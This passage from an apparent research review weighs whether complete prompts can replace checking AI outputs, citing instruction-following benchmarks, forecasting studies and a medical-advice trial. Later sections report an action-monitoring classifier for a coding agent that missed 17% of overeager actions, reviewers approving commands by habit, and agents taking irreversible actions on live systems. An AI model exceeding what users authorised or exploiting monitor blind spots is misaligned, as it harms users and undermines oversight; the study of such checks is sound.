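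A model can apply most rules correctly and still make at least one mistake in most of its answers. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, copy meaningless text while replacing certain words with others. Each replacement rule was equally simple and had only one right result. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. At 95% accuracy, if errors were independent, a text that needed 20 replacements would be entirely correct only about 36% of the time.

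### Hard tasks that a model can solve

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so the rules in each task were possible to satisfy. Each task was a conversation of four to ten user messages containing one to three rules about the form of the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models, meeting every rule in 48.4% of tasks, while the average was 25.1%.

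These rates are lower than users would see in ordinary work, because Xu and colleagues chose unusual rules and kept easy ones from dominating the set. But the rates show that a clear, consistent and solvable task can still fail more often than it succeeds.

Most models succeeded about a third as often with three rules as with one. For a model that succeeded 41% of the time with one rule, that is about 14%, twice the 7% expected if its chances of following each rule were independent (0.41³). The filter may explain the difference from Vasileva's finding, because it removed combinations of rules that were especially hard to satisfy together. Reasoning before answering raised the success rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

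The models broke rules from early messages no more often than rules from recent ones, so forgetting was not the main problem in these conversations. This may not hold in longer conversations. Kutomanov's review of earlier research describes SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once.

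A rule about the format of an answer can also make its content worse. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, adding a formatting requirement lowered one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Adding a requirement to make a specification more complete could therefore make a correct answer less likely.

### Rules for one part of a text

The number of rules matters less if each one applies to a small part of the work. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write documents on given topics. Some prompts gave an outline and attached rules to individual sections, with up to 80 rules in total. Others had no outline and far fewer rules, which applied to the whole text. The score is the weighted share of rules the document met.

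| Model | Rules attached to sections | Rules for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The large models did much better when the prompt tied each rule to a section, even though they had many more rules to follow. When Goldstein and colleagues added rules to other parts of the document, the strongest models' scores for a given section hardly changed, while GPT-5 nano's fell by about 5.5% at each step. GPT-5 nano was also the only model in the table that did better when the rules applied to the whole text. The two types of task used different documents, so the gap between the columns is only a rough measure of the benefit of tying rules to sections.

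The result suggests that a long specification should say where each rule applies. Even then, the chance of breaking at least one rule grows with the number of rules. If a specification has 40 rules and the model has an independent 96% chance of following each one, only about one output in five will follow them all.

### Requirements that conflict

As a specification grows, its requirements are also more likely to contradict each other. In Vasileva's simplest example, one rule bans the letter "e" and another requires the word "telephone". For the main test, a program rejected any random set of rules that no answer could satisfy. It rejected about 32% of sets with four rules and about 98% of sets with twelve.

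The number of pairs explains most of this increase. Four rules form 6 pairs and twelve form 66. Suppose any two rules have a 6.2% chance of conflicting, independently of the other pairs. The chance of at least one conflict is then

1 − 0.938⁶ ≈ 32% for four rules

1 − 0.938⁶⁶ ≈ 98.5% for twelve rules

Vasileva's rules all limited the same short text, so they conflicted far more often than the requirements in a typical prompt would. But a list of 19 requirements has 171 pairs, so even if only one pair in 200 conflicted, the list would have a 58% chance of containing a conflict.

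In ordinary work, requirements compete more often than they contradict each other outright. Yang and colleagues found that making a product description easy to skim conflicted with other formatting requirements. A model can usually still produce an output, but it has to give up part of one requirement, and the user may not notice which. Adding requirements to close gaps therefore carries the risk that Zowghi and Gervasi described. Saying which requirement takes priority would resolve some of these conflicts.

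Conflicts are harder to spot when different people write different parts of the specification. A developer may use the system prompt to ask for short answers, while a user asks for a full explanation. Each can check their own text without finding anything wrong.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers often keep standing instructions for a coding agent in a file that the harness adds to the context for every task. The file can supply facts that the agent could not guess, such as the command that runs a project's tests. But it also adds rules that do not apply to the current task, and the agent has to follow the relevant rules mixed in with them.

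The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark based on real agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Even the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely, according to Kutomanov's review. Models generally did worse when instructions were longer or had more constraints, and the paper recommends splitting large tasks into smaller ones with shorter instructions. However, people probably write longer instructions for harder tasks, so length may not cause all the extra failures.

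Yang and colleagues directly tested the effect of changing such instructions. They took a website-building prompt shared by users of the coding tool Cursor and tried several automatic ways to improve it. They scored the results on all the requirements, including any that the new prompt left out.

| Prompt for building websites | Length in tokens | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 431 | 44.1% |
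| Unhelpful requirements removed | 121 | 47.4% |
| Rewritten by OpenAI's prompt optimizer | 1,158 | 50.4% |
| Rewritten using a score for each requirement | 654 | 53.5% |

Removing almost three-quarters of the text slightly improved the result, so much of the original prompt did not help. But the two longer versions did better still, so length alone was not the problem. These results come from a single prompt, and the differences are small enough that the versions might rank differently with another.

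The same methods gave a similar pattern for Llama 3.3 70B on prompts with 19 requirements. Averaged over travel advice, product descriptions and code explanations, the model met 79.7% of all requirements with the original prompts. It met 83.5% when the prompts stated only the best subset found by a search program, which left out about half of the requirements on average. It met 85.5% after a program rewrote the prompts using scores for each requirement. The rewritten prompts put the requirements in a more logical order and merged related ones.

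Leaving out half of the requirements can help only if the model meets most of them by default. Yang and colleagues' earlier results show that those defaults are unreliable when a model or prompt changes. A developer who shortens an instruction file should therefore keep testing the requirements it no longer includes. Rewriting prompts worked slightly better on average, but the rewritten prompts sometimes dropped requirements too, so they need the same tests.

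The position of a rule can matter as much as its wording. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) placed an identically worded rule at different points in a document about data types. Compliance was 23% in one position and 42% in another. Stating the rule in both places led to lower compliance than stating it only in the better position. The whole effect came from one of the two systems tested. The other followed the rule 3% to 6% of the time wherever it appeared.

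Eliav also found that the best place to put the rules depends on the model. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. Writing the rules as a formatted list, plain text, prose or a table made no consistent difference, although Gemini did much worse with prose and tables when there were 40 or more rules. Repetition has worked better in long conversations. In a 2024 study that Kutomanov describes, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points.

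### Stated rules that agents break

An agent can also break a rule it is able to follow. This was rare in AM-Bench, where agents with full information complied in 98.7% of runs. The restricted tools came with a warning and were not needed for the task, so agents had little to gain from using them. Compliance may be lower when breaking a rule makes the work easier or the score higher.

Models also differ greatly in how often they break stated rules. In Vasileva's study, GPT-5.5 met every rule in 64.2% of its answers and Grok 4.1 in 11.3%. Every model received the same prompts, so differences in the specification cannot explain the gap.

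This limits any prediction that uses the specification alone. Someone who read the prompts without knowing which model would answer them would have to predict the same success rate for every model. A forecast halfway between the two rates, about 38%, would be 26 points too low for GPT-5.5 and 26 points too high for Grok 4.1. In the earlier formula, e depends on the task, model and harness together, but a reader of the specification sees only the task.

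A model's general reputation may not predict how reliably it will follow a given specification either. In Goldstein and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the nine main models when rules applied to sections, but came fifth when they applied to the whole text. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at rules about form, while Claude Opus 4.6 was best at rules about matters such as tone and audience. To predict reliability, one therefore needs results from the same model on similar requirements.

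A test of rule-breaking also needs to check for excessive caution, because an agent that refuses every task never breaks a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) therefore includes a control version of each scenario, where no rule applies and the action is allowed. In one scenario with a rule, a company's finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The benchmark states such a rule either in the user's instruction or only in an internal document that the task points to. Comparing results from the two placements can show whether agents treat a rule differently when they have to find it themselves.

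### Failures that belong to the scoring

Some apparent failures are correct outputs that the benchmark rejects. Hidden tests can check for something the task never stated. In the Terminal-Bench example, the tests look for a file in a location the task does not mention. The specification might still be complete for a user who would accept the file anywhere. Adding the location would raise the score without making the agent's work more useful to that user.

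An invented example shows how much this can distort a failure rate. Suppose 90% of an agent's outputs are right, but the tests reject a fifth of the right outputs and accept one in twenty of the wrong ones. The measured success rate is

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 72.5%

The benchmark would show a 27.5% failure rate, although 18 of those 27.5 percentage points would be correct outputs. Someone who read the score as an estimate of e would get 0.725 instead of 0.9, and might spend time improving a specification that was already good enough. Tests that accept too many incorrect outputs would make the estimate too high.

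LLM judges add uncertainty. When Xu and colleagues replaced one judge with another, a model's score on rules about things like tone shifted by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and found an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means complete agreement. Some of the gap between their best models and a perfect score may therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

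Programs that check exact rules can check the wrong text. Vasileva told the models to put the answer between markers so that a program could find it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers in only 47% of its responses. When they were missing, the program checked the whole response, including any reasoning that had leaked into it. Software that depended on the markers could not have isolated the intended answer in those responses, even though a user often could have done so easily.

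Eliav looked for this problem and found 72 suspicious responses, in which the model had repeated itself or included its planning. Of these, 43 contained an essay that followed the rules, so Eliav scored that essay instead. The other 29 never reached the required closing sentence and remained failures. The corrections changed the compliance rates by at most a few tenths of a point, but finding that out required reading the outputs.

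## Whether the input alone shows which outputs will be right

Even if complete specifications sometimes fail, a user could manage the risk by forecasting which tasks will succeed and delegating only those. Researchers have based such forecasts on the number of instructions, the missing details, the wording of the prompt and the difficulty of the task.

### Counting the instructions

*When Instructions Multiply* tested forecasts based only on the number of instructions in the prompt. In one of its two benchmarks, models write short texts, such as a blog post, with one to ten instructions. In the other, they write Python functions that follow one to six style rules. The instructions never conflict, and a program checks whether the output follows each one.

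The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which is a curve that converts the number of instructions, n, into the probability that a model follows all of them:

P(all followed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bn)))

The constants a and b come from a model's past results. The researchers tested the curve on writing tasks not used to fit it and compared it with other methods. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of fully correct texts.

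| Basis of the forecast | 5 instructions | 10 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates for each instruction given alone, multiplied together | 21 points | 34 points |
| Success rates for each instruction in a list of the same length, multiplied together | 4 points | 2 points |
| Number of instructions | 4 points | 2 points |
| Number and type of instructions | 3 points | 2 points |

The paper's summary puts the count-based forecast's error at about 10%, but the average errors were smaller, at 2 to 4 points for texts and 5 to 6 for code. The first method did badly because models follow an instruction less reliably in a longer list. The curve was less accurate beyond the range of its data. When the researchers fitted it to prompts with at most five instructions, its average error on prompts with ten was 15 points.

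Predicting the share of outputs that will be right is easier than predicting whether a single output will be, because chance errors largely cancel out in a group. GPT-4o followed all ten instructions in 21% of its texts. In a batch of 100 such texts, the share would typically fall within about 4 points of 21% (√(0.21 × 0.79 / 100) ≈ 0.04). For a single text, a forecast of 21% is off by either 21 or 79 points. Every prompt with ten instructions gets the same forecast, so the forecast can't separate the texts that will be right from those that won't (AUC = 0.5).

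The number of instructions in a prompt predicts correct output better when that number varies widely across prompts. GPT-4o's success rates imply an AUC of about 0.76 for an equal mix of prompts with one to ten instructions, but only about 0.60 for a mix with eight to ten.

These results don't show how completeness affects reliability, because the prompts stated every instruction that the program checked. If a user adds a requirement that the output had to meet anyway, the formula predicts a lower chance of success, even though stating the requirement may help.

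The study also shows how scoring can distort a forecast. It compared the program's verdicts with those of GPT-4o acting as a judge.

| Instructions | Fully correct according to the program | Fully correct according to the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten instructions, the GPT-4o judge must have passed more than half of the texts that broke at least one rule. It also missed most of the decline between five and ten instructions. A forecast fitted to its verdicts could be perfectly calibrated to them and still be about 44 points too high. Newer judges may do better.

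### Scoring the missing details

Pu and colleagues used a score that deals directly with completeness. Before deleting details from a task, they had a language model rate each one on two scales, with possible values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is 1 if the right value is obvious, 0.5 if the agent could find it by looking around and 0 if someone has to supply it. The priority of a detail is

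criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name makes the task fail and the agent cannot work out the right one. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing the folder. If guessability were an accurate estimate of pᵢ, the chance of guessing requirement i correctly, the score would be the expected loss from omitting that requirement.

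Pu and colleagues do not report how well the score matched the results of their trials, in which agents attempted each shortened task. The closest evidence comes from 233 shortened office tasks, which they chose partly by the score. In the trials, 63% proved critical, 23% divergent and 6% benign, while 8% had become different tasks.

The high share of critical versions is consistent with the score being useful, but there is no comparison with details that scored low. Some versions may also have counted as critical because the original task was too hard. On four of the 13 original office tasks, every reference model had failed even with the full description, so a version of one of those tasks would probably fail whichever detail was missing. When rating the details, the language model could also see the benchmark's scoring checkpoints or a record of a successful run, which an ordinary user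 would not have.

The researchers used the trials rather than the score to classify the final tasks, so they had to see what agents did with an incomplete prompt to find out how much the missing information mattered.

Counting the missing details would not have replaced the trials either. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved, in at least one of three attempts, 60.5% of the versions with one detail missing and 38.7% of those with two. This large difference in averages corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.60. That AUC compares prompts with one gap to prompts with two, so it doesn't measure how well someone could distinguish complete prompts from incomplete ones. It also depends on the mix of critical and benign gaps the researchers chose.

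### Looking for a pattern in the wording

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for features of wording that make results more consistent. They studied prompts for LLM judges, each written in five versions meant to have the same meaning. They classified 50 prompts by features such as the judge's assigned role, sentence structure, layout of the criteria, length and strictness of the required format. They then tested whether any feature predicted how closely different models agreed when scoring the same items.

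None did so reliably. The role given to the judge, for example, accounted for 34% of the variation in agreement among versions of a prompt, but a random grouping would do about as well. Randomly dividing five prompts into k groups accounts for (k − 1)/4 of the variation on average, which is 25% for two groups and 50% for three. The researchers confirmed this by shuffling the labels 10,000 times.

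Each step up a four-level scale of how strict the format instructions were was associated with a rise of 0.076 in kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. With the other features held fixed, the rise fell to 0.031 and was no longer statistically significant, evidently because the stricter prompts also differed in other ways.

This test measured agreement between models, which can all give the same wrong score. The versions were also meant to be equally complete, so the null result applies only to wording.

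Subasic and colleagues had more success when they also used the item being judged. They trained a classifier to predict whether a judgment would match the majority verdict from the five versions of the prompt. It correctly identified 85% of the judgments that did not match and 69% of those that did. Some of that success may come from detecting the type of question. Judgments from the original prompt matched the majority 94.7% of the time for yes-or-no questions, but only 44.0% of the time for questions scored on a longer scale.

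### Predicting success from the difficulty of a question

An assessor is a model trained to predict whether another AI system will succeed on a particular task. A router can use an assessor to send each request to the system most likely to handle it well. An assessor could also reject requests likely to fail.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) builds assessors from ratings of what a question demands. A language model rated 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, since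 multiple-choice questions are easier to guess correctly.

The researchers also estimated each system's ability on the 18 scales, as the level at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. For the actual forecasts, they trained a separate assessor for each of 15 systems, using the ratings and the system's past results. They compared these assessors with two that worked from the text of the question. The table shows the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate systems.

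| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The full text, read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Using a system's average accuracy as the forecast for every task would give an AUC of 0.5. The forecasts were also well calibrated, differing from the observed success rates by an average of about 1 point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

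The assessor based on word vectors did slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which kinds of text came from easy or hard benchmarks, and this did not transfer. Even the ratings were less predictive on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, the strongest system tested, with their AUC falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions and of varied training data. Systems have improved since then, so an assessor would need harder questions to predict their failures.

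None of the ratings measures whether the question is complete. Benchmark questions have stored answers and are generally meant to contain all the necessary information, so completeness varied too little to explain much of the result. The predictive power came mainly from difficulty and how easy the answer was to guess. The study therefore can't show how much a completeness rating would add to the forecasts. A direct test would have to vary completeness and difficulty separately, then compare forecasts made with and without each.

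Forecasts from the question alone also look weaker within a single benchmark. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models to predict success on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, without seeing the answer. Llama 3 70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B reached 78.2%. But Llama 3 70B answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do just as well. The trained models may still have ranked questions by likelihood of success better than chance, which accuracy does not measure.

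People also seem to find such forecasts difficult. Zhou and colleagues cite one study in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance, and another in which their predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. A user who reads a prompt and feels confident in the result may therefore have little basis for that confidence.

### Scores for the completeness of users' prompts

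A limited search found no study that compares ratings of how complete real users' prompts are with the correctness of individual outputs. Sayagh's study of GitHub issues comes closest, but it measured whether developers accepted the changes, and many of its criteria described the task rather than what the issue text left out.

Software can certainly assign a completeness score. *POaaS* (2026), which describes a system for improving prompts to small models on users' own devices, starts at 1 and subtracts penalties:

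- 0.25 for a prompt of fewer than 5 tokens, or 0.15 for one of 5 to 9
- 0.10 for a prompt of fewer than 15 tokens without a word such as "explain" or "context"
- 0.10 for a vague form such as "tell me about X" with no limits on time, format, audience or purpose

This score mainly measures length. If each word counts as one token, "Sort these surnames alphabetically" and "List our top customers" both score 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65, although only the first is close to complete. Any prompt of 15 tokens or more scores 1 unless it has one of the vague forms. The travel adviser's long system prompt would therefore score 1, even though it omits visa rules and weather warnings. The score may help a program decide when to expand a very short prompt, but it can't show that a task-specific requirement is missing.

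### What the output adds

The input alone cannot always show whether an output will be right, because success depends partly on what happens during the run. In AM-Bench, 18% of combinations of task, model and harness gave mixed results over three runs with the same full specification.

A model's internal state early in its reasoning can help predict whether its answer will be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads this internal state. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758. That figure is uncertain because the test included only 45 incorrect answers. Part of the signal may come from the difficulty of the question, which a probe can detect before any reasoning begins. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained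 probes at that earlier stage, when the model had read only the question.

Forecasts can improve further once the whole answer is available. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on past questions and answers from itself and seven other models, with each answer labeled right or wrong. On new MMLU questions, its AUC was 0.89 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B. Its probabilities were off by 2 to 3 points on average. It classified 83.6% of Gemma's answers correctly, compared with 78.8% from assuming that every answer was right. These AUCs are only slightly higher than the 0.84 that Zhou and colleagues obtained from questions alone, but Zhou's test mixed 63 kinds of task, which makes easy and hard questions easier to separate.

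Much of the benefit seems to come from the predictor checking the answers against its own knowledge. When the two large models were given the answers, Qwen2.5 72B, the stronger one, was better at predicting both models' results. That advantage disappeared when the researchers hid the answers.

Agreement between repeated answers is another clue to which answers are right, and it doesn't require a trained predictor. Suppose a system answers correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are divided equally among four wrong answers. Two independent answers agree with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, and 90% of agreeing pairs are right (0.36/0.40). If all the errors are the same wrong answer, the two agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and only 69% of agreeing pairs are right (0.36/0.52).

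Subasic and colleagues found some evidence that judges' scores are more reliable when different versions of the prompt produce the same score. Using only the cases in which more than half of the five versions agreed, they found correlations with human ratings of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55 on three datasets, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 when they averaged all five scores in every case. The improvement was negligible on the third dataset. On the other two, some of it probably came from leaving out difficult cases, but identifying those cases is useful if a person can review them.

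Agreement among answers is least informative when they all rest on the same wrong assumption, as with the repeated misreadings Richter and Papadakis found in coding models. If the sales manager's request omits the period and the system always assumes last month, five runs could produce identical lists that the manager would reject. A second model given only that request may make the same assumption and rate all five lists correct.

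## Whether a complete specification can replace checking the output

A prompt cannot show which of its outputs are wrong, but a user may still accept them all unread if errors are rare or cheap enough. Take the hospital manager who has to decide whether clinicians must check each discharge letter that an AI system drafts. To drop the check because the prompt is complete, the manager would need four premises:

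1. The specification states every requirement that matters.
2. The system meets stated requirements often enough.
3. That success rate holds for the letters the hospital will actually request and the model version it will actually use.
4. The hospital can tolerate the failures that remain.

If all four are true, reading every letter is wasted effort.

### The case for dropping the check

If a clinician needs five minutes to check each letter, checking 10,000 letters takes about 830 hours, which may cancel out much of the time the system saves.

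Some tasks also come close to meeting all four conditions. Suppose a company uses a model to convert the dates on its invoices to a single format. A few lines can state every requirement, including which number is the month. Future invoices resemble past ones, the company can keep using the same model version, and a clerk can correct a wrong date in seconds.

Another argument is that reviewers may add little. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and did worse either way than the AI alone. It also cites a study in which language models helped physicians only marginally with diagnosis, and the models did better on their own. However, those doctors were making their own judgements with AI advice, which is a different job from looking for mistakes in a finished document.

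### What people left out when they asked for medical advice

Bean and colleagues' study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested what happens when members of the public write the specification. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a reader should consider. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

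| Who named at least one relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Models, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models, in conversation with participants | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participants, in their final answers | Under 34.5% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. They had a written description of the case, so they could have supplied the details. The researchers point out that patients may not know which symptoms are important, which is why doctors interview them.

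Missing details explain only part of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than copying everything the model suggested. Participants would not have learned to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones by writing a fuller first message.

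Full information did not make the models dependable either. Given the whole scenario, they chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. Participants who used the models did so in under 44.2%, no better than the fourth group. In one extreme case, two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

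The participants were acting out a scenario, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better with the full scenario, but the researchers doubt whether those gains would carry over to conversations with the public.

A hospital can avoid many of these gaps by filling in the prompt from the patient's record and refusing to run it if a field is empty. This is the best argument for assuming that the specification states everything important. But a form contains only the fields its designers thought of, and the output may not show that something was left out. In AM-Bench, for example, agents finished tasks while breaking constraints that the instructions had omitted.

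### What a clean test record shows

Even with a complete specification, the manager has to check some of the system's outputs to learn how often they meet the stated requirements. At best, the specification lets the hospital check a sample and then stop.

Suppose clinicians check 300 letters and find no failures. If f is the true failure rate and letters fail independently, the chance of that result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when f is about 1%. A higher failure rate would produce a clean run of 300 less than about 5% of the time, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. For larger samples with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of letters checked.

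| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrong letters in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in the 300 letters would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Even with no failures, 100 of the next 10,000 letters could still be wrong, and the test would not show which ones.

The calculation assumes that the clinicians recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 letters come from 30 patients, with ten letters each, and the system gets either all or none of a patient's letters right, the test has only 30 independent cases and the limit rises to 9.5%.

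The sample must also resemble the real work. Suppose the tested kinds of letter make up 95% of the letters the hospital needs and fail 1% of the time, while an untested kind makes up the other 5% and fails half the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%, more than three times the rate in the test.

Bean and colleagues found that two convenient tests of language models were poor guides to how well people did when using them. The first test was medical exam questions about the same conditions the participants were trying to identify. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on the questions while participants using those models scored below 20%. The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients, each played by a language model. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios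 from real people. A hospital that ran 300 trials with simulated patients could therefore estimate their success rate precisely and still not know the rate for real patients.

Model updates can also change which requirements the model meets. The hospital would have to repeat at least part of the test after each update, or keep using the old version for as long as the provider offers it.

### What a check is worth

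If a system produces N outputs, a share f are wrong and a check catches a share c of the wrong ones, the number of errors that remain is

N × f × (1 − c)

For 10,000 letters with 2% wrong, a check that catches 90% of the errors leaves 20 instead of 200.

| What the hospital does | Wrong letters that remain |
|---|---|
| Uses the original specification without a check | 200 |
| Improves the specification so that 1% are wrong | 100 |
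| Keeps the original specification and adds the check | 20 |
| Does both | 10 |

To match the check without reading any letters, the hospital would have to cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.2%. But checks also reject good work. If this one wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,800 correct letters, clinicians would have to look again at those 490 as well as the 180 wrong ones, and only 27% of the flagged letters would contain an error.

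Checking an output pays when f × c × L is greater than k, where f is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of errors a check catches, L is the average cost of an undetected error, and k is the cost of a check. If a check costs €2, 2% of outputs are wrong, and checks catch 90% of errors, checking pays when an error costs more than about €111. If a better specification cuts the failure rate to 0.2%, that threshold rises to about €1,111. For errors that cost between those two amounts, the better specification replaces the check.

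A few severe errors can reverse that conclusion. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost €20 each and the remaining one costs €1 million. The average is about €10,000, so the check is easily worth its cost even at a failure rate of 0.2%. Yet the severe error occurs only once in 50,000 outputs, and a test of 300 would almost certainly miss it. The PocketOS deletion was an error of this sort, and Ji and colleagues list other cases in which agents from several vendors took irreversible actions on live systems. An organisation therefore has to judge the worst plausible error from what the system can do, because a clean test record is weak evidence of how severe an error could be.

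### Checks that share the specification's gaps

A check can catch a wrong output only if it tests for the requirement that the output breaks. For example, a program that checks only the length and order of the sales manager's list will pass a list that covers the wrong period. Suppose 100 of the 200 wrong letters break a requirement that is missing from both the prompt and the check. The check misses all of those letters and catches 90 of the other 100, so 110 wrong letters remain instead of the 20 that would remain if it caught 90% of all 200.

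Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model reads the user's messages and each action the agent proposes, then decides whether to allow the action. Of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the model allowed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

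In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), which did not specify whether the agent could overwrite the project's history. The check had to interpret the same vague instruction as the agent, so both could make the same mistake. Anthropic reports that changing the check's prompt did not fix this without unacceptable trade-offs.

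The same system shows the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Its fast first stage missed 6.6% of unwanted actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage, which reasons about the actions the first flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% (from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions) but raised misses to 17%.

LLM judges and test suites can also err on stated requirements, as the GPT-4o judge did in *When Instructions Multiply*. Before relying on a check, users need to estimate how many errors it catches by running it on outputs they know to be wrong.

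### Reviewers who approve by habit

The main advantage of a human reviewer over an automated test is that the reviewer may notice a problem nobody wrote down. But people stop looking closely when nearly everything they see is fine. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command before it ran, and Anthropic reported that they approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

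A high approval rate does not prove people are careless, because most commands were probably safe. To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on a coding task, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. At one point in each session, the approval request contained a clearly dangerous command.

| Who reviewed the dangerous command | Commands blocked | Share |
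|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that people blocked only six commands that the automated check had allowed. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would therefore have improved it by about half a percentage point. People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

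A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would miss 173 of the 200 in the 10,000 letters. This is probably the best argument for dropping human review, since a hospital that relies on such a reviewer pays for a check that finds few of the errors. But a low catch rate is no evidence that the letters are right, so it supports replacing the check with a stronger one.

The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything of their own. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the automated check to catch than the unwanted actions in the earlier evaluation.

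People seem to review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but they evidently don't approve plans by reflex. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A hospital could check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally planting a letter with a known error.

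### A short statement and a very long proof

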